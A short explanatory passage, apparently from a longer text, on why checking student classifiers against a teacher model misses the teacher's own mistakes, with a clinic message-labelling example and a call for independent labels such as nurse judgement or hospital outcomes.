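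All these checks compare the students with the teacher, so they can't reveal a mistake that the teacher shares. Suppose the teacher also mislabels 8 of the 20 messages that the clinic's students mislabel together each day, and is right on all the other agreed messages. Checking every agreed message against the teacher would reveal only 12 mismatches, giving an estimated error rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 2.4%. To find the other 8, the clinic needs labels that don't depend on the teacher, such as a nurse's judgement or a record of which patients went to hospital within a week.
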